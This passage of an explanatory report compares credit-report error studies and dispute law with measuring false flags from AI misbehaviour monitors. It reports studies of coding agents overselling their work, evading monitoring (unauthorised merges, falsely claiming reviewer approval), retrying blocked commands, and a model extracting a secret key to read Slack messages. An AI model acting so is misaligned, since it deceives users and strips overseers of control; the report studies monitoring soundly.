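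Any of these figures could be called "the error rate", and the second row could be counted more strictly. Of the 206 people whose reports changed, the bureaus acted on every disputed item for only 97 (9.7% of the sample). Another 56 people disputed items and got no change. The FTC did not count them as having confirmed errors, though it accepted that their reports might still be wrong. If the participants had been right about every item they disputed, 12% of reports would have gained a higher score, instead of just under 7%.

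The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) followed up a year later by interviewing 121 people whose disputed items the bureaus had left unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original entry was correct, so some of the disputes had been mistaken. The other 84 still believed that at least one item was wrong. No independent party investigated who was right. The bureaus may also have missed chances to persuade people, since 49 of the 121 said they had never received the result of their dispute.

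The researchers also checked whether deleted errors had come back by pulling new reports for 202 people who had won changes. A negative item had reappeared for two of them, or 1%, though with so few cases the true share could be as high as about 3.5%. Since 1996 the law has required furnishers to stop reporting information that turns out to be inaccurate, so this low rate was measured in a system with a specific rule against the problem.

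### Why other studies found fewer errors, or more

A year before the FTC's main report, the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC) published *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (Turner, Varghese and Walker, 2011), a study that the credit bureaus' trade association paid for. In the study, 2,338 people examined 3,876 reports, and corrections moved only 0.51% of the reports into a better risk tier, about a tenth of the FTC's 5.2%.

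Much of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. The FTC's 5.2% is a share of people, most of whom had three reports and so three chances of an error, while PERC's figure is a share of reports. The FTC's figure per report is 2.2%. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*, warn against mixing the two units, but their own abstract mistakenly gives the 2.2% as a share of participants.

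PERC's participants also disputed less. They read their reports alone, with a written guide, and had to file their own disputes. Only about two-thirds of those who found a potential error confirmed that they had filed a dispute, compared with 91% of the FTC's disputants, whose letters the associates had written. Neither study could confirm an error that nobody disputed. In their 2013 comparison, Turner and colleagues estimate that PERC's figure would have been 1.2% if the undisputed items had turned out like the disputed ones. That estimate is probably somewhat high because, as the FTC points out, 61% of the people who didn't plan to dispute thought the error was unimportant or weren't sure it was an error.

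That leaves a gap between 2.2% and 1.2%. PERC recruited from a market research panel that matched the population on age, income and similar traits, but not on credit scores. Of its participants, 53% had scores above 800 on the scale it used, compared with 42% of people nationally. PERC also used a different scoring formula and different tiers. The FTC's associates may also have helped people notice more errors. No one can separate these effects using the published figures, but together they could plausibly explain the remaining gap.

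Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found more errors than either. Its article *Almost half of participants in Credit Checkup study find errors* describes a February 2024 survey of more than 4,000 volunteers. Of those who managed to check their reports, 44% found at least one mistake, counting wrong names and addresses, and 27% found errors in account information, such as an unfamiliar debt.

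That 27% is best compared with the FTC's 26%, the share of people who disputed a potentially material error, because both figures count people's claims before anyone had checked them. The two nearly agree, but this may be a coincidence. Ejaz (2021) testified to Congress that only 11% of the nearly 6,000 volunteers in an earlier Consumer Reports survey found account errors. Credit reports may have become much worse in three years, or the 2024 survey may have attracted more people who already suspected a problem. Consumer Reports warns that its 2024 sample is not nationally representative.

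Consumer Reports describes the 27% in two ways. Its online summary, *Credit Checkup*, presents it as a share of the people who found an error, which would make it only 12% of everyone who checked. The press release and the letter that Consumer Reports (2024) sent to the industry present it as a share of everyone who checked. The second version is more likely, because under the first, 39% of the people who found errors would have had neither a personal nor an account error, and the survey reports no other kind.

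The studies also differed in who decided what was true. In the Consumer Reports surveys it was the person the report described. In the other two it was effectively the bureau and the furnisher, whose own record was under challenge. Some furnishers change any disputed entry whatever their records show, as Turner and colleagues note, which makes errors look more common than they are. Others trust their own records over a customer's bank statements, which makes errors look rarer. A bureau also deletes an account if the furnisher can't confirm that it exists. So whether an entry was changed doesn't reliably show whether it was wrong.

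Published figures about monitors could differ in the same way. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions and each operator runs 300 such sessions a month. If the errors are independent, each operator has a 26% chance of at least one wrong flag per month. The developer could report an error rate of one in a thousand while an operators' association reported that about a quarter of its members were wrongly flagged in a given month, and both would be correct.

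The effect of an error also depends on how people use the record. In the FTC's data, 4.1% of participants had a score change of at least 30 points on one or more reports, but only 1.6% had an average change that large across all three. A lender who averages the three scores would therefore be affected by fewer of the errors than one who buys a single report. Similarly, a monitor's false flags will do more damage under a rule that suspends an operator after one flag than under a rule based on the whole record.

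### What complaints and overturned decisions leave out

An easier approach is to count complaints, or disputed decisions that a reviewer reverses, as the old industry study did. Only 8% of the people in it who had been refused credit asked for their report, and 3% of those had the refusal reversed. Multiplying the two gives 0.24%, which people quoted as the share of refusals caused by errors. This calculation treats the other 92%, who never looked at their reports, as having no such errors.

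Most people don't check their credit reports, and few dispute them. In Britain, Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread* describes a representative survey of 4,193 people in July 2024, in which only 25% had checked their report in the previous five years. Of those, 32% had found a mistake. That is 8% of the whole sample, but the number of mistakes in the other 75%'s reports is unknown. In the United States, *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* cites a 2012 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimate that between 1.3% and 3.9% of people who use credit had disputed an item. When the FTC gave people a helper and a ready-made letter, 26% disputed an item.

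People who complain also differ from those who don't. Among the FTC's participants who had disputed something before the study, about 25% had an error that changed their score, compared with 13% of all participants. Some people also drop complaints they still believe in. Of the 84 people in the follow-up who thought their reports were still wrong, 42 planned to give up, most often because the matter wasn't important enough or didn't interest them.

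The number of complaints can also change for reasons other than accuracy. According to Consumer Reports, complaints to the regulator about errors in credit reports rose from 165,129 in 2021 to 430,600 in 2023. Errors are unlikely to have multiplied by 2.6 in two years, and part of the increase could easily come from more people knowing where to complain.

The overturn rate, the share of disputed decisions that a reviewer reverses, can be higher where errors are less common. Bureaus changed 86% of the disputed reports in the PERC study and 70% in the FTC's, but corrections raised the score of only 3.1% of all the reports that PERC's participants examined, compared with 6.6% of the FTC's. One possible reason is that people who have to file their own disputes mostly pursue the clear cases, and so win more often.

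Appeal figures can be far from a monitor's true error rate. In a hypothetical example, a company's monitor raises 1,000 flags, of which 600 are wrong. Thirty wrongly flagged operators and ten rightly flagged ones dispute their flags. The reviewer reverses 15 of the 30 disputed wrong flags and, by mistake, one of the right ones. The company can then report that 40% of disputed flags were overturned (16 of 40) or that 1.6% of all flags were (16 of 1,000), although 60% of its flags were wrong. The appeal counts that AI companies publish have the same weakness, however they are presented.

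Disputes also mostly reveal errors that hurt the person disputing. The FTC's associates warned participants that some corrections could lower their scores, and only 16 reports had their scores fall. The FTC treats that number as a minimum, since people rarely challenge a mistake that helps them. Similarly, an operator will not report that a monitor missed something, so appeals contain almost no information about recall.

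### How Transluce measured misbehaviour in real sessions

Transluce's work on coding agents, the source of the overselling figures in earlier sections, is the closest equivalent in monitoring to the FTC's study. Zhang examined about 8,600 real sessions to find out how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, without staging a test that the agent might recognise. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

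Besides overselling, the study measured "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. Examples include merging code into a project's main version without authorisation and falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. An AI judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions.

Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases. The team started with a short description of each behaviour and some annotated examples. Claude Fable expanded these into detailed instructions for the judge, which people then reviewed and rewrote. The team ran the instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the ones the judge rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. After several rounds of changes, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued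 as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent from each severe session, then decided whether the verdict should stand. People reviewed the disagreements and changed the instructions again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

The instructions for overselling show how the definition of a violation affects the count. The judge first lists what the agent told the user, then looks for evidence of each claim in the transcript. An agent can report that tests pass if it ran them and saw them pass, but if it ran none, it has oversold its work even if they would have passed. A violation still counts if the agent later corrects the claim, which raises the count. The severity rule lowers it, because a claim that the agent seems to have honestly believed is not severe. That exception covers misreading a log but not making up a result.

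The instructions also define a "tough call" as a session that would be judged guilty about half the time if it were judged repeatedly. Counting these sessions separately is useful because a single error rate would require classing every doubtful session as guilty or innocent.

Most of these checks looked at sessions that the judge had already rated severe. Those are the right sessions to check for false positives, but they provide little evidence about misses. The hand-labelled set could have revealed only a small number of misses.

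### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Even a careful judge makes some mistakes, and when misbehaviour is rare, a few false positives can make up a large part of the result. If t is the true rate, r the judge's recall and s its specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate), the judge will flag

observed rate = tr + (1 − t)(1 − s)

The first term is the real misbehaviour that the judge catches, and the second is the innocent sessions that it flags by mistake. Solving for t gives

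true rate = (observed rate + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

The table applies this correction to the 1.9% figure for monitor evasion. The recall and false-positive rates are assumptions to illustrate the correction, not measurements of Transluce's judge.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | True rate implied by a 1.9% finding |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.1% |
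| 80% | 1.9% | 0% |

In the third row, for example, specificity is 99% and recall is 80%, so the estimated rate of misbehaviour is (0.019 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.79, or about 1.1%. In the last row, a judge that wrongly flags 1.9% of innocent sessions would produce the whole finding even if there were no misbehaviour. Recall matters less here, since lowering it from 80% to 60% in the third row raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.5%.

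Transluce's own sessions can be used to check these assumptions. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would be expected to flag about 37 of the 3,671 sessions even if none warranted a flag. The result was 0.0%, so the judge flagged at most one, and its false-positive rate on those sessions was probably no higher than about 0.15%. If that rate also held for the public sessions, nearly all of the 1.9% would be real, and with 80% recall the true rate would be at least 2.2%.

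It is fairly good evidence that the finding isn't just noise. But the judge may well make more mistakes on other people's projects. An agent evaded monitoring only if the user hadn't given permission, and a user might have given it in a chat message or ticket outside the transcript. The judge could therefore do almost perfectly on Transluce's sessions and still be wrong about the public ones, in the same way the monitor was wrong about the backups.

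The correction is only as accurate as its input rates, and measuring a low false-positive rate takes many innocent sessions. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 of them could still have a false-positive rate of 3%, more than enough to produce a 1.9% finding by itself. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 innocent sessions with no false flags.

### A study of flags

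An independent team could measure a deployed monitor's errors by drawing random samples of flagged and unflagged sessions and having people judge both. Suppose a monitor flags 1,500 of a million sessions, and the team samples 300 of the flagged sessions and 3,000 of the others. If the judges find misbehaviour in 60 of the 300, precision is about 20% and roughly 1,200 of the 1,500 flags are wrong. Dividing those 1,200 by the nearly one million sessions without misbehaviour gives a false-positive rate of 0.12%, with a sampling range of only about 0.11% to 0.13%.

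Misses are much harder to measure. If the judges find misbehaviour in three of the 3,000 unflagged sessions, the monitor probably missed about 1,000 in all, but the figure could be anywhere from 200 to 2,900. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 59%. The team could narrow the range by sampling more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to match the full set. A company that wants to know only how often its flags are wrong would need just a few hundred careful reviews, so it has little excuse for not having that number.

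Measuring the error rate requires real sessions. METR has a public collection of labelled transcripts, but it cautions in *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) that the collection has few natural examples of concerning behaviour and that the prompted ones may lack realism. METR considers a strong result on the collection neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. OpenAI's audits of its ordinary internal traffic would be a better starting point.

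The judges should receive flagged and unflagged sessions mixed together, without the monitor's score or explanation. If the monitor stopped the agent, the team would have to cut the transcript just before the block, or the judges would know the session had been flagged. Two people should judge each session independently, and the team should report the cases they can't settle separately. To check the judges, the team could include some sessions with known answers. In their 2013 comparison, Turner and colleagues similarly propose planting errors in credit reports to see whether people spot them.

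The judges also need the operator's account, since the transcript may lack the document that authorised the work. The team should put the same questions to every operator in the sample, flagged or not. Otherwise the questions would reveal which sessions were flagged, and only accused operators could explain themselves. As in the FTC's study, a trained helper could go through the transcript with the operator, and the team should compare the operators who reply with those who don't. The judges should give more weight to documents from before the session, such as the maintenance ticket, than to explanations written afterwards.

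As in the credit report research, the team should also freeze the file. This means keeping the transcript as it stood when it was flagged, along with the monitor's version, instructions and threshold, because a newer version might not raise the same flag. The team could then rerun the old monitor with the missing ticket added. If the flag disappears, the cause was missing evidence. If it doesn't, the monitor probably misread evidence it had, and sending it more documents won't help.

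Finally, the team should publish its definitions and give separate figures for flags with any factual mistake, flags on behaviour that broke no rule, and wrong flags that stopped work or led to a penalty. It should report each figure per session and per operator. Readers could then see whether two companies' rates differ because of their monitors or because of what they chose to count.

AI companies publish too little about offline monitoring for outsiders to work out how much real misbehaviour it misses. GovAI studied what Anthropic and OpenAI have released, and knows of no other company that has released anything. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but a later filter can discard flagged ones, and Anthropic doesn't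 report how many reach a person.

GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment, how many synthetic attacks reach human review, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also asks them to make the attacks resemble real ones, since the other figures mean little otherwise. These recommendations all concern missed attacks, so a company could follow every one without revealing how often it wrongly flags an agent. To measure false positives in the same way, companies could also run known innocent sessions through the full system and publish how many reach a person, how many the reviewers wrongly escalate, and how long a wrong flag stands before somebody withdraws it.

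## What happens to a false flag after it has been raised?

By the time somebody withdraws a false flag, other systems may have copied it and people may have acted on the copies. Credit reporting has long had this problem, because several companies usually hold the same entry.

### How one credit error becomes several

Suppose a lender wrongly records that a borrower has missed three payments and reports this to all three national credit bureaus. That one mistake produces three false entries. If one bureau fixes its entry, the other two stay wrong unless the lender corrects them as well.

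The lender may then sell the debt to a collection company, which reports it again under its own name. The file can now contain two bad debts, though the borrower never missed a payment. A sale can also make an old debt look recent. To prevent this, the statute reproduced by J. J. Keller requires a business that reports an account as sent to collection to supply the date of delinquency within 90 days. Wolters Kluwer's *Requirements for Persons Who Provide Information to Agencies* explains that bureaus need this date to keep out-of-date debts off their reports.

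Some errors start at the credit bureau, whose matching software can merge the records of two people into a "mixed file", often because their names are similar. These errors are hard to correct because every entry may be accurate for one of the two people. A lender that checks its records will find that the debt is real, and may confirm it without noticing that it belongs to someone else.

Deleted entries can also come back. Lenders typically send bureaus new data every month, so if a lender doesn't fix its own records, its next update can restore what the bureau removed. In its follow-up study, the FTC found that this had happened to only 1% of the people it checked, under a law that restricts restoring deleted entries.

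### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerns a product that the credit bureau TransUnion introduced in 2002. The U.S. Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom Americans generally may not do business. For an extra fee, TransUnion checked a person's name against this list and put an alert on their credit report if it matched. It compared only first and last names, even when it had a birth date.

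Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent describes an earlier lawsuit over the same product. TransUnion had told a car dealer that Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, matched Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. Cortez tried to have the alert removed, but TransUnion kept it in place for years. A jury awarded her $50,000 in damages and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive award to $100,000. TransUnion then began requiring an exact match of names and calling the result a "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

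In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The alert on his credit report stated that his name "matches name on the OFAC database". OFAC is the Treasury office that keeps the database. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a terrorist list and refused to sell him the car. According to the lower-court account that TransUnion (2020) filed with the Supreme Court, the report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and included a listed person born in the 1960s. The salesman still would not check further, and Ramirez's wife bought the car instead.

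Vorys' *A Record FCRA Verdict Entered Against TransUnion* reports that TransUnion blamed the incident on reports getting "garbled" in several transmissions before they reached the dealer. By the time the salesman repeated it, a possible match had become a definite accusation. Ramirez then asked TransUnion for his file and received a copy without the alert. A separate letter mentioned the possible match but did not include instructions for disputing it.

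Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters over about seven months. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent 1,853 of these people's reports to potential creditors during those months, but not the reports of the other 6,332.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could seek damages for TransUnion's careless matching. A person must have suffered a concrete harm to sue in federal court. The majority found that sending out a misleading alert causes a harm much like defamation, even if the person is labeled only a "potential" match. It compared the other 6,332 alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send them later could at most justify a court order to prevent it. Thomas replied that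 Congress had given each person a right to careful procedures, and that violating that right is injury enough. He also thought the risk was substantial, since TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the alerts in seven months.

The majority's distinction works less well for monitors. A credit file has little effect until a lender asks for it, but an AI company can act on a flag in its own database without sending it to anyone. The majority also doubted that a company publishes a file by handling it internally, unless somebody reads it. But a flag can stop a task or tighten an account's restrictions without anybody reading it. An operator that lost money this way would have suffered a concrete harm under the Court's test, though it would still need a law that gave it a claim.

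### Making a correction travel

The Court was deciding who can sue after an error spreads. Other rules are meant to make corrections spread as well. The main ones are in the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* and in the official summary of furnishers' duties, which TenantData's *Notice to Furnishers of Information* reproduces.

| Event | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| A furnisher determines that it reported something wrong | The furnisher corrects it and notifies every bureau that received it |
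| A bureau changes or deletes an item after a dispute | The bureau tells the furnisher |
| The borrower asks for past recipients to hear of a deletion | The bureau notifies those the borrower names, if they received the item in the past six months, or two years for employment reports |
| A dispute remains unresolved and the borrower files a statement | The bureau marks the item as disputed in later reports and includes the statement or a summary |
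| A furnisher wants a deleted item put back | The furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau tells the borrower in writing within five business days |

Bureaus must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing. The national bureaus must run an automated system that lets a furnisher report an error to all of them.

These rules leave some gaps. A bureau has to delete an item that nobody can verify, but the furnisher has to tell the other bureaus only if it finds an error, so an unverifiable entry may remain in their files. Past recipients learn of a deletion only if the borrower asks for them to be notified and knows whom to name. An AI company could do better fairly easily by logging every system and person that receives a flag, then notifying all of them when it withdraws the flag.

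### Where an agent's flag goes

For AI agents, the first effect of a false flag is often a stopped task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated as having critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI warns that these safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. Elsewhere, such as in the API that customers' software uses to call the model, the task stops.

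If a false flag stops an agent partway through a task, the unfinished work can cause further errors. Suppose a maintenance agent switches off nightly backups to free disk space, planning to switch them back on after it deletes old files. If the monitor stops the agent before then, the company has no new backups, and a monitor that checks the server the next morning might flag the disabled backups as sabotage. The second flag would appear to support the first, even though the first caused it. Any task that changes a system in several steps carries the same risk.

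A false flag can also lead to a valid one if the agent retries the blocked command. When Codex's automatic reviewer blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction not to attempt anything substantially similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety test that starts just after such a block and counts a retry as a failure. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying, and Astra never failed. Retrying breaks the rule even if the original block was a mistake, so overturning the block doesn't clear the agent of the retry.

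Alerts can also reach a user's employer. OpenAI monitors internal use of Astra, including by its own employees, and the system pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI doesn't describe using these alerts to judge employees, but a manager elsewhere could do so after receiving an alert about an "unauthorised mass deletion" and not checking it.

OpenAI says that Astra refuses a broader range of potentially risky cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk, and that its monitoring systems take in more context for high-risk users. It doesn't say whether a flag on an agent's behaviour can contribute to that assessment. If it can, one false flag could lead to more. If closer monitoring tripled a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session, an innocent operator's chance of at least one false flag in 300 sessions would rise from 26% to 59%, and the extra flags would seem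 to confirm that the account was risky. The added context could also reduce false flags by including evidence that the work was authorised.

Flags might also become training labels. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and its internal monitoring covers training runs, but it doesn't say that flags from customers' sessions decide what it penalises. If a developer penalised an agent based on unchecked flags, the agent could learn to refuse deletions that its users had clearly ordered. A new monitor trained on the same labels would learn the old monitor's mistakes, and the developer might take the agreement between the two monitors as a sign that both were right.

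### Flag counts as evidence about a model

OpenAI uses flag counts to compare models. It took 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. Another AI system simulated the tools' replies. The monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour on a scale that goes up to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

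Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this result as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the flags were independent, the true reduction would probably be between 30% and 69%.

But these are counts of flags, and OpenAI doesn't mention a human check of all 107. If 20 of each model's flags were wrong, the correct flags would number 14 for Astra and 53 for Sol, a reduction of 74%, so errors that affected both models equally would have made Astra's improvement look smaller than it was. Misbehaviour that the monitor missed could have the opposite effect if it missed more of Astra's. The monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information.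 If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, these counts could have come from two models that behaved equally badly.

Some of the flags may also result from missing context. In one published example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI notes that the conversation did not show explicit permission to take the key, but the user might have given permission elsewhere, as the engineer did in the maintenance ticket.

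Level 4 is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that its monitor has assigned this level only by mistake or in artificial tests, so every level-4 flag on real work has been false. This is consistent with the base-rate arithmetic, since level 4 is the rarest and most serious accusation. Neither model in the comparison received a level-4 flag.

OpenAI says the comparison is most useful as an additional signal about the risk of using Astra internally, which seems a fair description. Other tests in the system card also favour Astra, though by varying amounts. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra's advantage was only two- to threefold in realistic work environments, while in one cybersecurity test the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to zero.

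If OpenAI later found that some of the flags were wrong, it would need to correct the published comparison as well as the individual records. It has already corrected the system card once, revising Astra's health scores after finding a fault in how it had run the tests.

### Counting one flag twice

Copies of a flag are especially misleading when a system treats them as new evidence. Suppose that one session in 1,000 involves serious misbehaviour, so the odds that a given session is bad are 1 to 999. A flag from the monitor in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, multiplies those odds by 90:

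(1/999) × 90 = 90/999, or about 1 to 11

This is a probability of about 8%. The monitor passes that estimate to a second system, which decides how to treat the account. The second system also receives the flag itself and, not knowing that the 8% already takes it into account, multiplies by 90 again:

(90/999) × 90 = 8,100/999, or about 8 to 1

The probability is now 89%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the session. A third system that made the same mistake would raise it to 99.9%.

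In a million sessions, this monitor would flag 900 bad ones and 9,990 innocent ones. If the company suspended an account whenever the probability that its session was bad exceeded 50%, a single flag, correctly counted once, would not lead to a suspension. Counting each flag twice would put all 10,890 flagged sessions over the limit, though about 92% of them would be innocent.

Multiplying the odds again for the second flag would be justified if it came from an independent monitor with the same error rates. A copy of the first flag will exist whether the session was bad or innocent, so it should leave the odds unchanged. Many real cases fall in between. If a second monitor also lacks the maintenance ticket, it might repeat half of the first monitor's false flags and 90% of its correct ones. Its agreement would then multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, raising the probability that the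 session was bad from 8% to 14%.

Credit files have a similar problem when a lender and a collection company both report the same debt. A reader could mistake the two entries for separate failures to pay, unless the entries show that they come from the same debt.

### What the record must carry

To prevent double counting, every flag needs an identifier that stays with it when another system copies it. Any risk score or training label based on the flag should carry the same identifier, so that a later system can tell it is not separate evidence. The record should also list the monitor, its version, and the evidence it received. A reviewer could then see, for example, that two monitors agreed only because neither had the ticket.

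The record needs both the date of the behaviour and the date of the flag. If a company rescans old transcripts with a new monitor, a deletion from March could produce a flag in November, and without the March date the flag might look like a second offence. Credit reporting uses the date of delinquency for a similar purpose.

The flag's status should be one of a few fixed values, such as unreviewed, confirmed, withdrawn or unresolved, and every system that passes the flag on should have to include its status. A free-text phrase like "potential match" is too easy to drop. A withdrawn flag should usually stay on file, marked as withdrawn, because if it were deleted, the next scan could raise it again as new. The company can limit who has access to the withdrawn flag and exclude it from risk scores and published counts.

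Finally, the record should show whether the operator disputes the flag and, if so, briefly why. In the backup case, the operator could write one sentence saying that the maintenance ticket had ordered the deletion, with a link to the ticket. Anyone who later received the flag could check this explanation against the ticket, even if the AI company had not yet decided whether the flag was false.

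## How do credit report disputes work, and where do they fail?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main American law on credit reports since 1970, lets a borrower dispute a wrong entry with either the credit bureau or the furnisher, the company that supplied the information. A bureau that receives a dispute usually asks the furnisher to check the entry. In both cases, the law requires an investigation and sets deadlines. But many disputes end when the furnisher compares the entry with its own records, which may contain the same mistake.

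### A dispute with the bureau

Suppose again that a lender has wrongly recorded three missed payments. The borrower writes to a credit bureau to ask for a correction and encloses bank statements that show the payments. The bureau must investigate free of charge, on a timetable set by the U.S. Code.

| Time limit | What the bureau must do |
|---|---|
| 5 business days after the dispute arrives | Notify the furnisher and pass on all the relevant information the borrower supplied |
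| 30 days after the dispute arrives | Finish the investigation and correct, delete or keep the entry |
| 5 business days after finishing | Send the borrower the result in writing, with a revised report |
| 15 days after the borrower asks | Describe how it checked the entry |

The 30 days can become 45 if the borrower sends more relevant information during that time. The bureau can't use the extra days if it has already found that the entry is wrong or can't be verified.

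The bureau must send the bank statements to the furnisher and must also review and consider them itself. If nobody can verify the entry, the bureau has to correct or delete it, so missing records count in the borrower's favour.

If the bureau helps a borrower who lost a dispute write a statement, it may limit the statement to 100 words. The borrower can also ask how the bureau checked the entry and which furnisher it contacted. This right is limited because the bureau has to describe its procedure but does not have to hand over the furnisher's evidence. The bureau could answer completely and truthfully by saying only that it asked the lender and the lender confirmed the entry.

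Credit bureaus resolve one narrow type of dispute from a document alone, without asking the furnisher. If a veteran sends proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for a medical debt, the bureau must delete the debt from the veteran's report.

Congress added much of this detail later. Until 1996, a bureau only had to investigate within "a reasonable period of time", and the words "reasonable reinvestigation" date from 2003.

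### Going directly to the furnisher

Borrowers once had to send every dispute through a credit bureau, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Furnisher Requirements Under the FACT Act ‘Accuracy and Integrity’ Implementing Regulations* explains. Regulation V, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, now also lets them write to the furnisher, the company that gave the bureau the information. The CFPB's *Direct disputes* lists what a furnisher must investigate, including whether the person owes the debt, what its terms are and whether the person paid on time.

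The borrower has to identify the account, explain what is wrong and include supporting documents. The furnisher then has the same time as a bureau to investigate and reply. It doesn't have to investigate disputes about a person's name or address, most public records, or information that came from another furnisher. It can also refuse to investigate a dispute that it reasonably believes was prepared by a credit repair organisation, a business that offers to improve people's credit records for a fee.

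Borrowers generally cannot sue a furnisher for mishandling a dispute sent directly to it, because the duty they can enforce in court begins only when a bureau forwards the dispute. A careful borrower therefore sends the same evidence to both the bureau and the furnisher.

Furnishers must also have written policies on the accuracy of what they report. The Federal Trade Commission's version of this rule is in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The policies must suit the furnisher's size and the complexity of its work, and it must review them periodically. A good policy can correct a faulty process that would otherwise produce thousands of separate disputes.

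CFPB examiners have found furnishers that broke these rules. In a January 2025 order, the CFPB found that American Honda Finance, an auto lender, had reported inaccurate or incomplete information over five years and had handled disputes unreasonably. The company agreed to pay customers $10.3 million, plus a $2.5 million penalty (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*).

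### What reaches the furnisher

Bureaus send most disputes about debts through an online system called e-OSCAR, which Equifax owns jointly with three other consumer reporting agencies. The CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), filed against Experian, describes the one-page form sent through the system. The form identifies the borrower, shows the account as the bureau currently reports it, and gives a three-digit code for the type of dispute. It sometimes includes a short description, and the bureau can attach documents. The furnisher answers with a two-digit code telling the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry. The bureau and the furnisher usually have no other contact about the dispute.

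The borrower's explanation can easily get lost in this process. The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) reports that the three national bureaus received about 8 million contacts from people starting disputes in 2011, covering 32 to 38 million items. The bureaus themselves resolved about 15% of disputes about accounts and sent the other 85% to furnishers. Only 26% of disputes in the system included any explanatory text, and the bureaus generally did not forward documents.

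The bureaus can now forward documents, but they also have more disputes to handle. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), an order that Equifax accepted without admitting or denying its findings, puts its volume at about 765,000 disputes a month, or more than 9 million a year at one bureau. The CFPB may not have counted these disputes the same way contacts were counted in 2011.

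The codes can also misdescribe a dispute. Suppose a borrower owed $5,000 and the lender accepted $3,000 as full settlement but still reports $2,000 as overdue. According to the CFPB, Experian's website has no option for a settled account and tells such borrowers to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sends the lender a code that disputes the account's status, even though e-OSCAR has a separate code for settlements. A clerk at the lender might check the status, find $2,000 outstanding and confirm the entry. The clerk would have no reason to look for a settlement agreement unless Experian had attached it or mentioned it in the description.

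The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, argues in its two *Automated Injustice* reports, from 2009 and 2019, that bureaus reduce detailed complaints to codes and then accept whatever the furnisher answers. Chi Chi Wu of the centre, a longtime critic of this system, calls the bureaus' investigations "perfunctory" in its *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit*.

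### Why comparing records misses the error

A furnisher can answer the form most quickly by comparing it with its own database. If the database wrongly shows three missed payments, the furnisher's monthly update will have put the same mistake in the bureau's file. The bureau fills in the form from that file, so the form and the database match. They would also match if the borrower had missed the payments, so the match isn't evidence of whether the record is right or wrong.

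The comparison can find only errors that arose after the data left the lender, such as a date that the bureau garbled. Suppose borrowers dispute 100 entries and 40 are wrong, 30 because of errors in the lenders' own databases and 10 because of later errors. A flawless comparison would correct those 10 and "verify" the other 90, a third of which would still be wrong.

A reviewer at an AI company would have the same problem if they checked a disputed flag against only the partial record the monitor had read.

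### Three rulings on what an investigation requires

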